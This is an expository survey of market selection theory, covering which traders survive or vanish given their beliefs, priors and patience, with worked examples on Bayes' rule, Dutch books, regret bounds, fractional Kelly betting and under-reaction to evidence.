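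Even forecasts that converge to the truth do not guarantee survival. Beker gives the example of an event that always happens and a person who, in period t, gives it a probability of 1 − 1/t. The forecasts become as accurate as one likes. But starting from period 2, the probability this person gave to the actual history is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (t − 1)/t = 1/t,

which converges to zero. In a market with an equally patient trader who was sure of the event from the start, the doubter would vanish. If the doubt in each period were 1/t² instead, the product would converge to one half, and the doubter would survive. Errors have to shrink fast enough for their total cost to stay finite.

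Sandroni's definition of accurate predictions covers distant events as well as the next period. Suppose an event is certain to happen in every period, but a trader in period t gives probability 1/t to its not happening. Her forecasts for the next period approach the truth, yet she always gives zero probability to the event continuing forever. The distinction also matters when Bayesian learners compete, since they can all approach the truth but at different speeds.

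### When indices are equal

The theorem implies that a trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. It does not imply that all traders with the highest index survive, or determine what happens among them.

When the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and about 0.789 have the same relative entropy. Suppose a market has two traders with these forecasts, equal discount factors, logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth. Each "yes" lowers the log of the 0.6 trader's relative wealth by about 0.27, and each "no" raises it by about 0.64. Because "yes" occurs with probability 0.7, the expected change is zero. The log of relative wealth therefore follows a random walk without drift, which goes arbitrarily far in both directions.

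Both traders survive, but they rarely have similar amounts of wealth. After 10,000 periods, the standard deviation of the log of their wealth ratio is about 42, so the probability that one of them holds more than 99 per cent of the wealth is about 91 per cent. Eventually the other trader recovers and holds nearly all of it. The price moves back and forth between 0.6 and 0.789 forever, and is close to 0.7 only while wealth passes from one trader to the other.

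Suppose a third trader knows the true probability, 0.7, but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, while the other two have the discount factor of about 0.971 that makes all three indices equal. The 0.789 trader is ahead when there have been more "yes" periods than expected, and the 0.6 trader is ahead when there have been fewer. The 0.7 trader has a substantial share of wealth only when the number of "yes" periods is very close to its expected value. If it is ten too low, they have about an eightieth of the 0.6 trader's wealth, assuming all started with equal wealth. After 10,000 periods, the standard deviation of the number of "yes" periods is about 46. The 0.7 trader still survives, because the count keeps returning to its expected value, but the fraction of periods in which they hold a noticeable share shrinks to zero.

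With four or more states, a trader who does well only when all the counts are near their expected values can vanish despite having the highest index. The deviations of the counts from their expected values form a random walk with one dimension fewer than there are states. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its starting point, but in three or more dimensions it eventually leaves that neighbourhood and never returns.

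To determine which traders survive, Blume and Easley represent each belief by the logarithms of its odds and draw the smallest convex shape that contains the beliefs of all traders with the highest index. The wealth share of a trader at a corner comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again, while a trader strictly inside the shape vanishes if the random walk has enough dimensions. With equal discount factors and distinct beliefs, every trader with the highest index is at a corner, so only differences in patience can put a trader inside.

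Prices then come arbitrarily close to each corner trader's beliefs again and again, and may eventually stay away from the true probabilities even if a surviving trader knows them. In Blume and Easley's illustration with three states and three equally inaccurate traders, the price moves around within the triangle formed by their beliefs, which may not contain the true probabilities.

Two arbitrary fixed forecasts would tie exactly only by coincidence, so the index normally determines who survives. Ties matter more when forecasts change with events, because a trader can then match rivals' average accuracy by copying their forecasts.

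### Comparing a trader with the whole market

The 2006 paper also contained a more general test for vanishing, its Theorem 8, which allowed for learning and different discount factors. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, disproved this theorem with a counterexample, and Massari's 2017 paper explains the error. The test adds up each trader's expected loss of log-likelihood in each period, given the history so far. If discount factors are equal and one trader's total exceeds a rival's by an amount that grows without limit, the theorem implies that the trader vanishes. This is correct when the gap grows in proportion to time, as it does between fixed forecasts with different relative entropies, so the result for the survival index still holds. When the gap grows more slowly, the test can give the wrong answer about which trader vanishes.

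Massari's example uses a fair coin, with one trader who always puts the probability of heads at 1/3 and another who always puts it at 2/3. Because they are equally wrong, the lead switches between them forever. A third trader copies the forecast of whichever one is ahead and forecasts 1/2 when they are level. All three have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. The copier vanishes, even though its forecast is never less accurate than either of the others' and is exactly right whenever they are level, which happens infinitely often. Theorem 8 would imply that the other two vanish instead.

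When the other two traders are level, the copier gives the next outcome a probability of 1/2, but the trader who takes the lead gives it 2/3. The ratio of the copier's wealth to the leader's is therefore multiplied by 3/4. The copier then makes the same forecasts as the leader, so the ratio stays the same until the other two are level again, when the next toss reduces it by another quarter. After ten such tosses, the ratio is less than 6 per cent of its starting value. On average, about 80 such tosses occur in 10,000.

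The copier's wealth converges to zero relative to whichever rival is richer at the time, but the richer rival keeps changing. The copier is often far richer than the rival who is behind, so their wealth does not converge to zero relative to either rival alone. Comparing the copier with each rival separately therefore does not reveal the convergence.

Massari's condition makes exactly this comparison. A trader vanishes if and only if

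βᵢ^t × pᵢ(h) / (the largest value of βⱼ^t × pⱼ(h) among all traders)

converges to zero with probability one. Earlier results gave conditions under which a trader certainly vanishes. This one also guarantees that a trader who does not meet it does not vanish. It needs finitely many traders and the same premises about resources and preferences, but the beliefs can take any form that satisfies the premise about zero probabilities.

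The proof uses the price today of one unit of consumption after a particular history h. Massari shows that this price always stays within fixed multiples of the sum of all traders' discounted probabilities, βⱼ^t × pⱼ(h). If a trader's own discounted probability becomes negligible compared with that price, they find consumption after that history far too expensive and buy almost none. With finitely many traders, comparing with the sum amounts to comparing with its largest term.

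When traders have equal discount factors, the sum is proportional to the probability that a Bayesian would give the history after starting with equal weights on all the traders' beliefs. A trader therefore vanishes if and only if the probability of the history under their belief, divided by the Bayesian's probability, tends to zero. With logarithmic utility, prices match a Bayesian's forecasts, and Massari's result extends this match to other attitudes to risk, though only up to a constant factor.

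The comparison has to use total likelihood because slow losses do not show up in an average per period. The copier vanishes even though its average loss per period converges to that of the other two traders. For the same reason, a learning algorithm can achieve low regret and still vanish in competition with a Bayesian who can learn the truth, as *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reports.

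A trader who copies the market price instead of the leader can do better. Massari considers a market where total consumption is constant, everyone has the same discount factor and the same attitude to risk, and the lead keeps changing among traders whose beliefs remain distinct. With logarithmic utility, the price copier keeps a constant share of total consumption. If everyone is more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, the price copier takes over. The other traders all believe they have found bargains, and people this cautious respond to good prospects by saving less, so the price copier saves more than the rest of the market. If everyone is less cautious than logarithmic utility implies, the others save more and the price copier vanishes.

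In a market with the 0.6 and 0.789 traders, a cautious price copier could end up with nearly all the wealth. The price would still swing between 0.6 and 0.789, because the copier has no independent forecast and takes no side in the other two traders' bets.

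## Fixed forecast, fixed prior and fixed plan

The survival condition compares how much probability each trader assigned, before trading began, to the history that later occurred. A trader can commit in advance to a forecast, a prior or a plan, and these commitments have different consequences. The condition therefore does not imply that traders vanish because they commit too early.

A trader with a *fixed forecast* assigns the same probabilities to the next period's outcomes in every period, whatever they have observed. A trader with a *fixed prior* has one probability distribution over whole paths of outcomes and judges every plan by it. Their forecast for the next period can still change a great deal, because under that distribution past outcomes may be evidence about future ones. A trader with a *fixed plan* chooses at the start what to do after every possible history, and then does it.

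The 0.6 trader has a fixed forecast, and therefore also a fixed prior. Compare a trader who starts out thinking that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be the true probability of "yes". After n occurrences in t periods, Bayes' rule gives this uniform-prior trader a forecast of

(n + 1) / (t + 2).

The forecast starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.667 after a single "yes", and is about 0.696 after 70 occurrences in 100 periods. But the prior over paths stays the same. It assigns the opening "yes, yes, no" a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the later forecasts all follow from path probabilities like this one.

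After "yes, yes, no", the trader with the uniform prior forecasts 0.6, the same as the trader who always forecasts 0.6. Another "yes" would raise the first trader's forecast to 0.667 and leave the second's unchanged. We can therefore infer little about a trader's prior from a single forecast.

Applying Bayes' rule every period leaves the 0.6 trader's forecast unchanged because, under their prior, past outcomes carry no information about future ones. It would therefore be wrong to say that this trader refuses to update. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2010) gives the example of someone who is certain that a coin is fair. After 100 heads in a row, Bayes' rule still requires them to forecast a 50 per cent chance of heads.

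The uniform-prior trader also fails to learn some obvious patterns. If the outcomes alternated between "yes" and "no" for 100 periods, this trader would still forecast exactly 0.5 for the next one. Their prior covers only independent draws with an unknown probability, so they could not learn the alternation from any amount of data.

### Every forecasting rule fits some prior

A theorem in Blume and Easley's handbook chapter shows that Bayes' rule doesn't exclude any way of forecasting. For any rule that specifies a forecast for the next period after every possible history, there is a belief over paths whose conditional probabilities are exactly those forecasts.

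For example, a trader might forecast 0.6 for the first 100 periods and then switch permanently to 0.7 if "yes" has occurred more than 65 times. A Bayesian could make the same forecasts without abandoning a belief, by believing from the start that the process itself changes after period 100, depending on the count so far. We can construct this Bayesian's prior by multiplying the forecasts along each history to get that history's probability. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" always add up to 1, so the probabilities of a history's two continuations add up to the probability of the history itself. Kolmogorov's extension theorem guarantees that probabilities with this property come from a distribution over infinite paths, and that distribution is the prior.

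Blume and Easley add that an observer who saw all of a trader's one-period forecasts could not show that the trader had broken Bayes' rule without already knowing something about the trader's beliefs. A theorist can exclude forecasts only by restricting the patterns that the trader considers possible or the weights the trader gives those patterns. The survival theorems therefore apply to trend-followers and believers in lucky streaks as well as to statisticians, as long as their plans are consistent with their forecasts.

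That last condition is restrictive because people also trade on events further away than the next period. Suppose a trader starts out certain that the probability of "yes" is 0.6 in each period but, after a first "yes", unexpectedly changes the forecast to 0.8. At the start, this trader gives "yes, yes" a probability of 0.36 and "yes, no" a probability of 0.24. They will accept a bet that wins 12 after "yes, no" and loses 8 after "yes, yes", since the expected gain and the expected loss are both 2.88. After the first "yes", they will also accept a bet that loses 12 if "no" comes next and wins 3 if "yes" does. Together, the two bets break even after "yes, no" and lose 5 after "yes, yes", so the trader can lose money but cannot make any.

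Such a combination of bets is a *Dutch book*. If the trader had expected to change the forecast, they would have given "yes, yes" a probability of 0.48 and "yes, no" only 0.12, and would have refused the first bet. Weinstein proves that, for someone who accepts any bet with a non-negative expected value and considers no history impossible, following Bayes' rule is equivalent to being safe from Dutch books. It is also equivalent to never reversing a decision about the same bet as information arrives.

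### Planning once or deciding every period

In the usual description of a complete market, traders make all their decisions at the start. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on Blume and Easley's model, describes a market that meets once, before the first period, with a price for consumption after every possible history. Traders sell all their future income at these prices and use the proceeds to buy a complete consumption plan. After that they only deliver what they have promised, and the model assumes that their promises are enforced.

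In the other description, traders meet every period and buy Arrow securities that pay in the next one. Blume and Easley treat the two as descriptions of the same equilibrium. After a given history, the price of the Arrow security for a particular next state is the single market's price for consumption after that history followed by that state, divided by its price for consumption after the history alone.

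The 0.6 trader consumes the same amount after "yes, yes" whether the market meets once or every period. In this example, the 0.6 trader and the 0.7 trader each have a wealth of 100, logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, and there are 10 units to consume in every period. If the market meets once, the 0.6 trader spends 5 × 0.95² × 0.36, or about 1.62, on consumption after "yes, yes". Each unit costs 0.95² × 0.425, or about 0.384, where 0.425 is the average of the traders' probabilities for "yes, yes", 0.36 and 0.49. The 0.6 trader buys about 4.24 units. If the market meets every period, this trader's wealth falls to 92.3 after the first "yes" and 84.7 after the second. The trader then consumes 5 per cent of it, again about 4.24 units.

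The match does not depend on logarithmic utility. After a history h, a trader who decides afresh uses their updated probabilities to rank the plans they can still afford while honouring their debts. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each longer history is its original probability divided by p(h), the original probability of h. Dividing all these probabilities by the same number leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. If some continuation after h were better than the planned one, including it from the start would have improved the original plan by p(h) times the discounted gain, so the original plan would not have been the best.

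*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls this property dynamic consistency and points out that economists rely on it whenever they treat a series of decisions as a single choice made in advance. Expected-utility maximisers who revise their probabilities are guaranteed to carry out their plans only if they use Bayes' rule. According to *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004), Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility with personal probabilities, took the idea of a single choice further. He explained, half in jest, that one should think of an "act" as a strategy adopted once and for all before birth.

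The equivalence holds only if what a trader does after one history does not alter the payoffs after another. Otherwise, a change that looks like an improvement after one history might lower the trader's payoff after another, and following the plan could be better than deciding afresh. The standard model meets this condition because traders take prices as given and nobody rewards or punishes them for what they would have done in other circumstances.

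It also needs preferences that treat each history separately, as expected utility does. Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability for red fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above one third.

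Now suppose someone announces whether the ball is yellow before these people choose between black and red. If it is not yellow, the two cases are identical from then on. Anyone who considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both, and so abandon one of their two plans. To keep both plans, they have to consider what they would have won if the ball had been yellow.

### The theorems penalise priors

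In the standard model, two traders with the same prior, preferences and wealth consume the same amounts after every history, even if one is bound to a plan and the other reconsiders it every period. If the prior is wrong enough for one to vanish, the other vanishes at the same rate.

Traders who commit to fixed plans can still end up with very different wealth. Suppose the 0.6 trader and the uniform-prior trader have equal initial wealth, logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, and both buy their whole consumption plans in advance. If "yes" occurs 700 times in 1,000 periods, the uniform-prior trader will be about 87 million times as rich as the 0.6 trader. The uniform-prior trader's prior allowed for learning, so at the start they gave this history a much higher probability and bought much more of the consumption that would follow it.

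This agrees with Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem, in which discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Committing to a plan does not in itself harm a trader, but committing to a wrong forecast does, because a prior that rules out learning then loses likelihood forever.

### Is vanishing a mistake?

A trader who vanishes loses nearly everything but may have done nothing wrong by their own standards. Before trading starts, the 0.6 trader thinks the chance of 700 or more "yes" periods in 1,000 is about 3 in 100 billion. Claims to consumption after such histories are almost worthless to them, so they sell these claims to the 0.7 trader, who will pay a good price, and get claims on histories with about 600 "yes" periods in exchange. If "yes" occurred exactly 600 times, the 0.6 trader would end up about 6.4 billion times as rich as the 0.7 trader.

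Blume and Easley explain selection by this kind of trade, in which each trader gets a good price according to their own probabilities. Massari similarly describes traders who each expect a high return on their savings along the paths they think likely.

The 0.6 trader also doesn't come to regret the plan as the losses mount. They may wish they had been luckier, but because they update by Bayes' rule, they find after every history that the rest of the plan is still the best one they can afford.

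One reply is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of someone buying a painting, who can be mistaken about the risk of theft but not about which picture she prefers. They also describe a graduate student whose beliefs are consistent but deluded. He is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world, so when he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him.

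Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) apply this objection to financial markets in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. They argue that traders with wrong beliefs make decisions they would reject if they knew the true probabilities. The usual test of efficiency doesn't account for this, because under it each trader's position is evaluated using that trader's own beliefs. They propose evaluating everyone's position using the true probabilities as well.

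The two tests can disagree even about a single round of betting. Suppose the 0.6 and 0.7 traders each invest 100 at a price of 0.65. The 0.6 trader values their position as highly as a certain payment of 100.54, and the 0.7 trader values theirs at 100.56. These values add up to about 201.1, although the securities will pay out only 200. By the true probability of 0.7, the 0.6 trader's position is worth only 98.4. Certain payments of 99 to the 0.6 trader and 101 to the 0.7 trader would therefore make both better off by the true probability, but the 0.6 trader would refuse 99 for a position they value at 100.54.

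Blume and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whatever the truth is. If everyone used the same probabilities, an efficient division would keep the ratio of any two traders' marginal utilities the same after every history of a given length. When traders disagree, the ratio in a complete market changes with the likelihood ratio of their beliefs. If two traders with different beliefs both consume, the outcome therefore can't be efficient under any true distribution. They also show that, with equal discount factors, efficiency by the true probabilities keeps everyone's consumption above some positive floor. So an observer who sees an equally patient trader vanish can tell that the outcome is inefficient by the true probabilities without knowing them.

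This helps the trader less than it seems to. If the true probability were 0.6, the 0.6 trader would be right to refuse 99, because their position would be worth 100.54. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that market designers know no more about the truth than the traders do, and look for limits on trade that would do well across a range of possible truths.

*Regret* is another standard for judging traders by their results, and it does not depend on anyone's prior. It is the log wealth that a trader has lost, up to a given date, relative to the best constant investment rule in hindsight. If "yes" occurs in 70 per cent of periods, the 0.6 trader's regret is about 2.2 after 100 periods and 21.6 after 1,000. Anyone with the record of outcomes and investments can calculate it. Easley and colleagues formally connect regret to survival.

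The trader's defence shows that a trader can be ruined without making a planning mistake, and that no argument based only on the 0.6 trader's own probabilities will persuade that trader to change the plan. It doesn't show that those probabilities were reasonable. The critics show that the trader could have been better off, judged by the true probabilities, and that outsiders can find evidence of this. But a trader who is certain of 0.6 will attribute that evidence to chance. Vanishing doesn't prove that a trader's beliefs were wrong, because an impatient trader who knows the true probabilities can also vanish after choosing to consume early. When discount factors differ, that outcome can be efficient by the true probabilities.

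A trader who wants to be open to outside evidence can start with a broader prior or be prepared to break Bayes' rule occasionally. Weinstein shows that breaking the rule costs little if the trader does it rarely. The certain loss from a Dutch book is at most the probability the trader initially assigned to ever changing their model in this way, multiplied by the most they wager along any history.

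For example, the 0.6 trader could decide to drop the forecast if "yes" occurs more than 636 times in the first 1,000 periods. They put the chance of this at just under 1 per cent, so if they never wager more than 100 in total, no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than 1. If the true probability is 0.7, they will almost certainly drop the forecast. Suppose that "yes" occurs 700 times and the trader adopts the observed frequency as the new forecast. If they have been buying Arrow securities one period at a time, their wealth then stops shrinking relative to the 0.7 trader's, but the 0.7 trader is already about 2.4 billion times as rich and remains so.

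## A wrong prior against competitors who learn

So far the 0.6 trader has mostly lost to a rival who knew the true probability of 0.7 from the start. Few real competitors know it, and a rival who has to learn it makes mistakes along the way, so a trader with a nearly correct fixed forecast can be ahead for a while. How long the lead lasts depends on what the rival has to learn. Unless stated otherwise, all traders in this section have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, so two traders' relative wealth changes in proportion to the relative probabilities they assigned to the outcomes so far.

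### Any weight on the truth is enough

Suppose a trader thinks the true probability is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.85, and considers all four equally likely. The probability this trader assigns to any history is the average of the four models' probabilities, so it is at least a quarter of the 0.7 model's. The trader's wealth therefore never falls below a quarter of what a trader certain of 0.7 would have had from the same start. In general, a Bayesian who gives the true model a prior weight of w has, on every path, at least w times the wealth that model would have produced. Easley and colleagues prove this by noting that the Bayesian's wealth is a weighted average of the wealth the individual models would have produced.

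As evidence accumulates, the Bayesian's earnings from the three wrong models become negligible. If the Bayesian and the 0.7 trader started with equal wealth, the Bayesian's wealth settles at a quarter of the 0.7 trader's, or a fifth of the total.

A weight of one in a million would also be enough for survival, though perhaps with only a millionth of the wealth. Easley and colleagues simulate two Bayesians, one who starts with equal weights on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and another who starts with equal weights on those three and 0.5. Both survive. Their initial weights on the truth, 0.7, are a third and a quarter, so their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3. The second trader loses money early on because of the unnecessary model and never recovers it, but the loss does not grow.

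### The price of estimating more

The uniform-prior trader spreads their weight over every probability between 0 and 1, so they give no positive weight to any single value, including 0.7, and the guarantee above does not apply. Their forecast still converges to 0.7, but so slowly that their share of wealth falls towards zero. If "yes" occurs in exactly 70 per cent of periods, the uniform-prior trader has about a ninth of the 0.7 trader's wealth after 100 periods, an eighty-seventh after 10,000 and less than an eight-hundredth after a million.

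Blume and Easley give the general formula. If a Bayesian spreads a smooth prior over d unknown parameters, the log wealth lost relative to the true model grows as

(d / 2) × ln t,

apart from a constant and a random term that does not grow with time. When two equally patient Bayesians can both learn the truth, the one who has to estimate more parameters vanishes.

For example, a rival might let the probability of "yes" depend on the previous outcome. This rival estimates one probability for periods that follow a "yes" and another for periods that follow a "no", starting with a uniform prior for each. If the draws are independent, both estimates converge to 0.7, but each uses only part of the data. With outcomes in their expected proportions, the rival has about a fortieth of the one-parameter trader's wealth after 10,000 periods and about a four-hundredth after a million.

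The simpler model wins only if it is true. Suppose the probability of "yes" is really 0.85 after a "yes" and 0.35 after a "no". The one-parameter trader still settles on 0.7, and after 100 periods their expected log wealth is about 14 below that of a trader who knows the true probabilities. The two-parameter trader is less than 4 below. The market therefore favours the smallest model that contains the truth, and a trader who leaves out a real dependence loses much more wealth than they gain by having fewer parameters to estimate.

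### Survival in terms of regret

Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret against the best constant investment rule in hindsight. Easley and colleagues show that, at every date, the log of two traders' wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant set by their initial wealth. Both regrets use the same benchmark, so it cancels. A trader therefore survives if and only if, with probability one, their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant.

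Even the 0.7 trader has regret, because the best rule in hindsight fits the frequency that happened to occur. If "yes" occurs 73 times in 100 periods, that rule puts 73 per cent into "yes", and the 0.7 trader's regret is about 0.22. The trader's expected regret approaches one half with two states, and (S − 1)/2 with S states. A Bayesian who gives the truth a weight of w has at most ln(1/w) more regret than this trader, so their expected regret also stays below a fixed limit.

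A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of periods, whatever the outcomes. Simple methods that adjust the investment a little after each outcome guarantee regret of order √t, and more elaborate ones guarantee order ln t. The uniform-prior trader is also a no-regret learner, because with two states their regret never exceeds ln(t + 1), even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Easley and colleagues point out that the same investment rule appears in computer science as a version of the exponential weights algorithm, where it doesn't need a prior to justify it.

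| Trader | How regret grows if the true probability stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Knows 0.7 | expected regret stays bounded |
| Bayesian with a finite list that includes 0.7 | expected regret stays bounded |
| Uniform-prior trader | about ½ ln t |
| Simple no-regret learner | at most of order √t |
| Bayesian with a finite list that omits 0.7 | in proportion to t |

Total regret determines survival, so a learner can vanish even if its regret per period tends to zero. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a rival considers only a finite list of values that includes 0.7. The trader with a uniform prior then loses nearly all its wealth to that rival. Two learners whose regrets both grow as ln t also cannot coexist if one regret grows, say, twice as fast as the other.

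A Bayesian whose finite list of models omits the truth is in the worst position. If the list contains only 0.6 and 0.85, the forecast converges to 0.6, as the price did in the market with only those two traders. Regret then grows by about 0.022 per period, and any no-regret learner eventually drives the Bayesian out. Easley and colleagues observe that such a Bayesian can forecast any mixture of the listed models but always converges to a single model, even when a mixture would earn more.

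A Bayesian who makes small errors in applying Bayes' rule can fail to learn the true model even when it is one of the models considered. Easley and colleagues consider a learner who chooses between the true model and a false one. In each period, the learner gives the new observation slightly too much weight and past evidence slightly too little, or the reverse, with equal probability. If the error is 10 per cent, each period multiplies the weight of past evidence by 0.9 or 1.1. The errors average zero, but one of each multiplies the weight by 0.99, so old evidence typically loses half its weight about every 138 periods. The learner's beliefs never settle, and regret grows in proportion to time.

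### How long a nearly right forecast lasts

These results concern the limit, but a trader may care more about the next thousand periods. Easley and colleagues estimate how long a Bayesian with a slightly wrong list can expect to hold more than half the wealth against one rival who starts with the same amount. Suppose there are two states, and let e be the distance between the true probability and the best forecast on the list. The relative entropy is then at least 2e², so after t periods the trader's log loss is at least about 2e²t. The trader falls behind once this exceeds the rival's loss from learning.

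The resulting upper bound is of order 1/e² if the rival's regret is bounded, 1/e³ if it grows as ln t, and 1/e⁴ if it grows as √t. For example, if the rival's regret is exactly √t, the two losses are equal after 1/(4e⁴) periods, which is 2,500 for an error of 0.1 and 25 million for an error of 0.01.

The middle bound is loose, because solving the equation more exactly gives a time of order (1/e²) × ln(1/e), which grows more slowly than 1/e³ as the error shrinks. Calculations for fixed forecasts against the uniform-prior trader fit this growth rate.

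| Fixed forecast | Periods until the trader expects to be behind the uniform-prior trader |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 7 |
| 0.6 | about 70 |
| 0.65 | about 420 |
| 0.69 | about 18,100 |

*The true probability is 0.7. "Behind" means that the expected log of the wealth ratio has turned against the trader with the fixed forecast.*

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the lead last about 260 times as long. At one bet a day, the 0.69 trader would expect to be ahead for about 50 years. At one bet a minute, the lead would last less than two weeks.

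These are expectations, and the actual date depends on luck. If "yes" occurs in exactly 70 per cent of periods, the 0.6 trader stays level with the learner until about period 100. The learner does somewhat better if the frequency is above or below 70 per cent, because their forecast follows the observed frequency.

Some learners are much slower than this one. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7 and a Bayesian considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so its best forecast is off by 0.1. The rival chooses among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 using UCB, a standard algorithm. UCB tries each option in turn, then increasingly favours those that have performed best while still testing the others occasionally. During the first 10,000 periods, the Bayesian held at least half of the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-period run, the rival held almost all the wealth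 almost all the time.

With a forecast of 0.8, the Bayesian loses about 0.028 in log wealth per period, or 140 after 5,000 periods. The UCB learner was level with the Bayesian at about that time, so it must have lost a similar amount by testing 0.9 and 0.3. The uniform-prior trader would have lost less than 4. UCB uses only the results of its chosen option, although each outcome in this market also reveals what the other options would have earned. A trader with a wrong forecast can therefore last for thousands of periods against a learner that ignores this extra information, but only for dozens against one that uses it.

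### Keeping rejected models alive

A Bayesian who has learned the true probability can be slow to adjust if it changes. Suppose a trader considers only the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the true probability is 0.7 for the first 1,000 periods. The evidence against 0.3 is then about 339 on the log scale. If the true probability then becomes 0.3, each period removes about 0.339 of that evidence, so the trader needs roughly another 1,000 periods to change their mind. Over that time they lose about 339 in log wealth relative to someone who noticed the change at once.

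Easley and colleagues propose a small change to Bayes' rule. After the usual update in period t, the trader adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights to sum to one. After 1,000 periods, the weight on 0.3 is therefore about one in a million rather than practically zero. The evidence to overcome is only about 14 on a natural-log scale, so the trader changes their mind after about 40 periods.

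If the truth never changes, this adds little regret, because the terms 1/t² have a finite sum. Easley and colleagues prove that regret then stays bounded with high probability. If the truth changes a fixed number of times, regret against someone who knew in advance when the changes would occur grows only as ln t, but that is enough for the trader to vanish if such a person is in the market. The method also fails if the true probability is not on the list, because it retains only the models the trader already has.

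### Switching after a large enough loss

Easley and colleagues' second proposal is for a trader whose list omits the truth. The trader invests as a Bayesian but also records what a no-regret algorithm would have earned on the same outcomes. If the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind, the trader switches permanently to the algorithm.

It is hard to decide how far behind a trader should fall before switching. A Bayesian with a correct list can fall behind by bad luck, and switching on a false alarm would replace bounded regret with growing regret. The proposed threshold therefore grows slightly faster than √t, which keeps the probability that a trader with a correct list switches within T periods to at most 1/T. If the list is wrong, total regret still grows more slowly than the number of periods.

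The threshold is so high that it offers little protection in practice. Suppose the Bayesian from the simulation, who considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, plans for a million periods, and no forecast may go below 0.1 or above 0.9. The formula then triggers the switch only after about 560,000 periods, when the trader has lost about 15,800 in log wealth. After the switch, their losses relative to the algorithm stop growing, so they formally survive against a rival who has used it all along, but their share of the wealth has thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

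The guarantee for positive prior weights suggests a cheaper safeguard, which is to give half of the prior weight to the list and half to the uniform prior. On every path, the trader then keeps at least half of what either prior alone would have earned. They survive against someone who knows the truth if it is on the list, and keep pace with the uniform-prior trader if it is not. In the example, they would expect to be about 7 behind the true model, rather than 15,800, after 560,000 periods.

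Both safeguards require the trader to doubt their own list of models. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, objects that a Bayesian is by definition certain that one of those models is true, and so sees no reason to insure against all of them being wrong. This objection applies to a trader who already holds a narrow prior, but someone designing a trading rule can still choose a broader one at the start.

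### Betting a mixture of one's own belief and the price

Many gamblers and investors who follow Kelly's rule stake only a fixed fraction of the amount it prescribes. They usually justify this *fractional Kelly* betting as a way to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as using the full rule with the belief

λ × own belief + (1 − λ) × market price.

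The fraction therefore measures how much traders trust themselves relative to the market. In Bayesian terms, if a trader's belief rests on 20 observations and they think the market price reflects 80, the appropriate fraction is 0.2.

Suppose the 0.7 trader owns nearly everything, so the price is about 0.7. A 0.6 trader who puts a weight of 0.2 on their own belief and 0.8 on the price then bets as if the probability were 0.68. Their log relative wealth falls by about 0.0009 per period, compared with 0.022 if they bet on their own belief alone. They therefore take about 2,500 periods to lose nine tenths of their relative wealth, instead of about 107. They still vanish, because any fixed positive weight on their own belief keeps their forecast wrong.

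The rule slows the growth of a trader's wealth when the trader is right. At a price of 0.6, a trader who correctly puts the probability at 0.7 and stakes half the Kelly amount has a growth rate of about 0.016 per period instead of 0.022, about a quarter less.

Betting a fraction also changes prices. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs, all using a fraction of 0.2, betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price kept fluctuating long after the event's frequency had settled. It closely followed a weighted frequency in which each outcome counted 4 per cent less with every period, so an outcome from 17 periods ago had half the influence of the latest one. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread across beliefs than when everyone used the full rule.

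A trader who wants to be sure of surviving can instead include "the market price is always right" as a model in their prior. If total consumption is constant, someone who bets by the price alone keeps a constant share of wealth. By the same argument as before, a trader who gives this model a weight of a quarter always keeps at least a quarter of their initial share. Fractional Kelly betting has no such floor because it restores the same mixture every period, in effect taking money from the part that follows the price to replace what the other part has lost.

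### Reacting too little to evidence

In experiments, people often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Massari asks whether this ruins them in competition with a Bayesian who starts from the same finite list and sees the same outcomes. After each outcome, the under-reacting trader computes the Bayesian weights but moves its own weights only a fraction α of the way towards them.

Suppose both traders consider 0.6 and 0.85 equally likely, so they start with a forecast of 0.725. After a "no", the Bayesian lowers the forecast to 0.668. With α at 0.2, the under-reacting trader lowers it only to 0.714.

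The Bayesian eventually settles on 0.6, but the under-reacting trader never does if α is below about 0.75. Suppose the under-reacting trader has given 0.6 almost all the weight. Each "yes" multiplies the small weight on 0.85 by about 1.08, and each "no" multiplies it by about 0.875. Since "yes" occurs seven times in ten, the weight on 0.85 tends to grow. Under Bayes' rule the factors would be 1.42 and 0.375, and the weight would tend to shrink because the large decreases would outweigh the more frequent increases. The under-reacting trader therefore keeps forecasting a mixture of 0.6 and 0.85, and the Bayesian vanishes because this mixture is on average closer to the truth than 0.6 is.

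Massari proves this result for any finite list of models, provided that some mixture of them fits the long-run frequencies better than any single model does and that the trader under-reacts strongly enough. If the list contained only 0.5 and 0.6, both traders would settle on 0.6, and under-reaction would bring no advantage.

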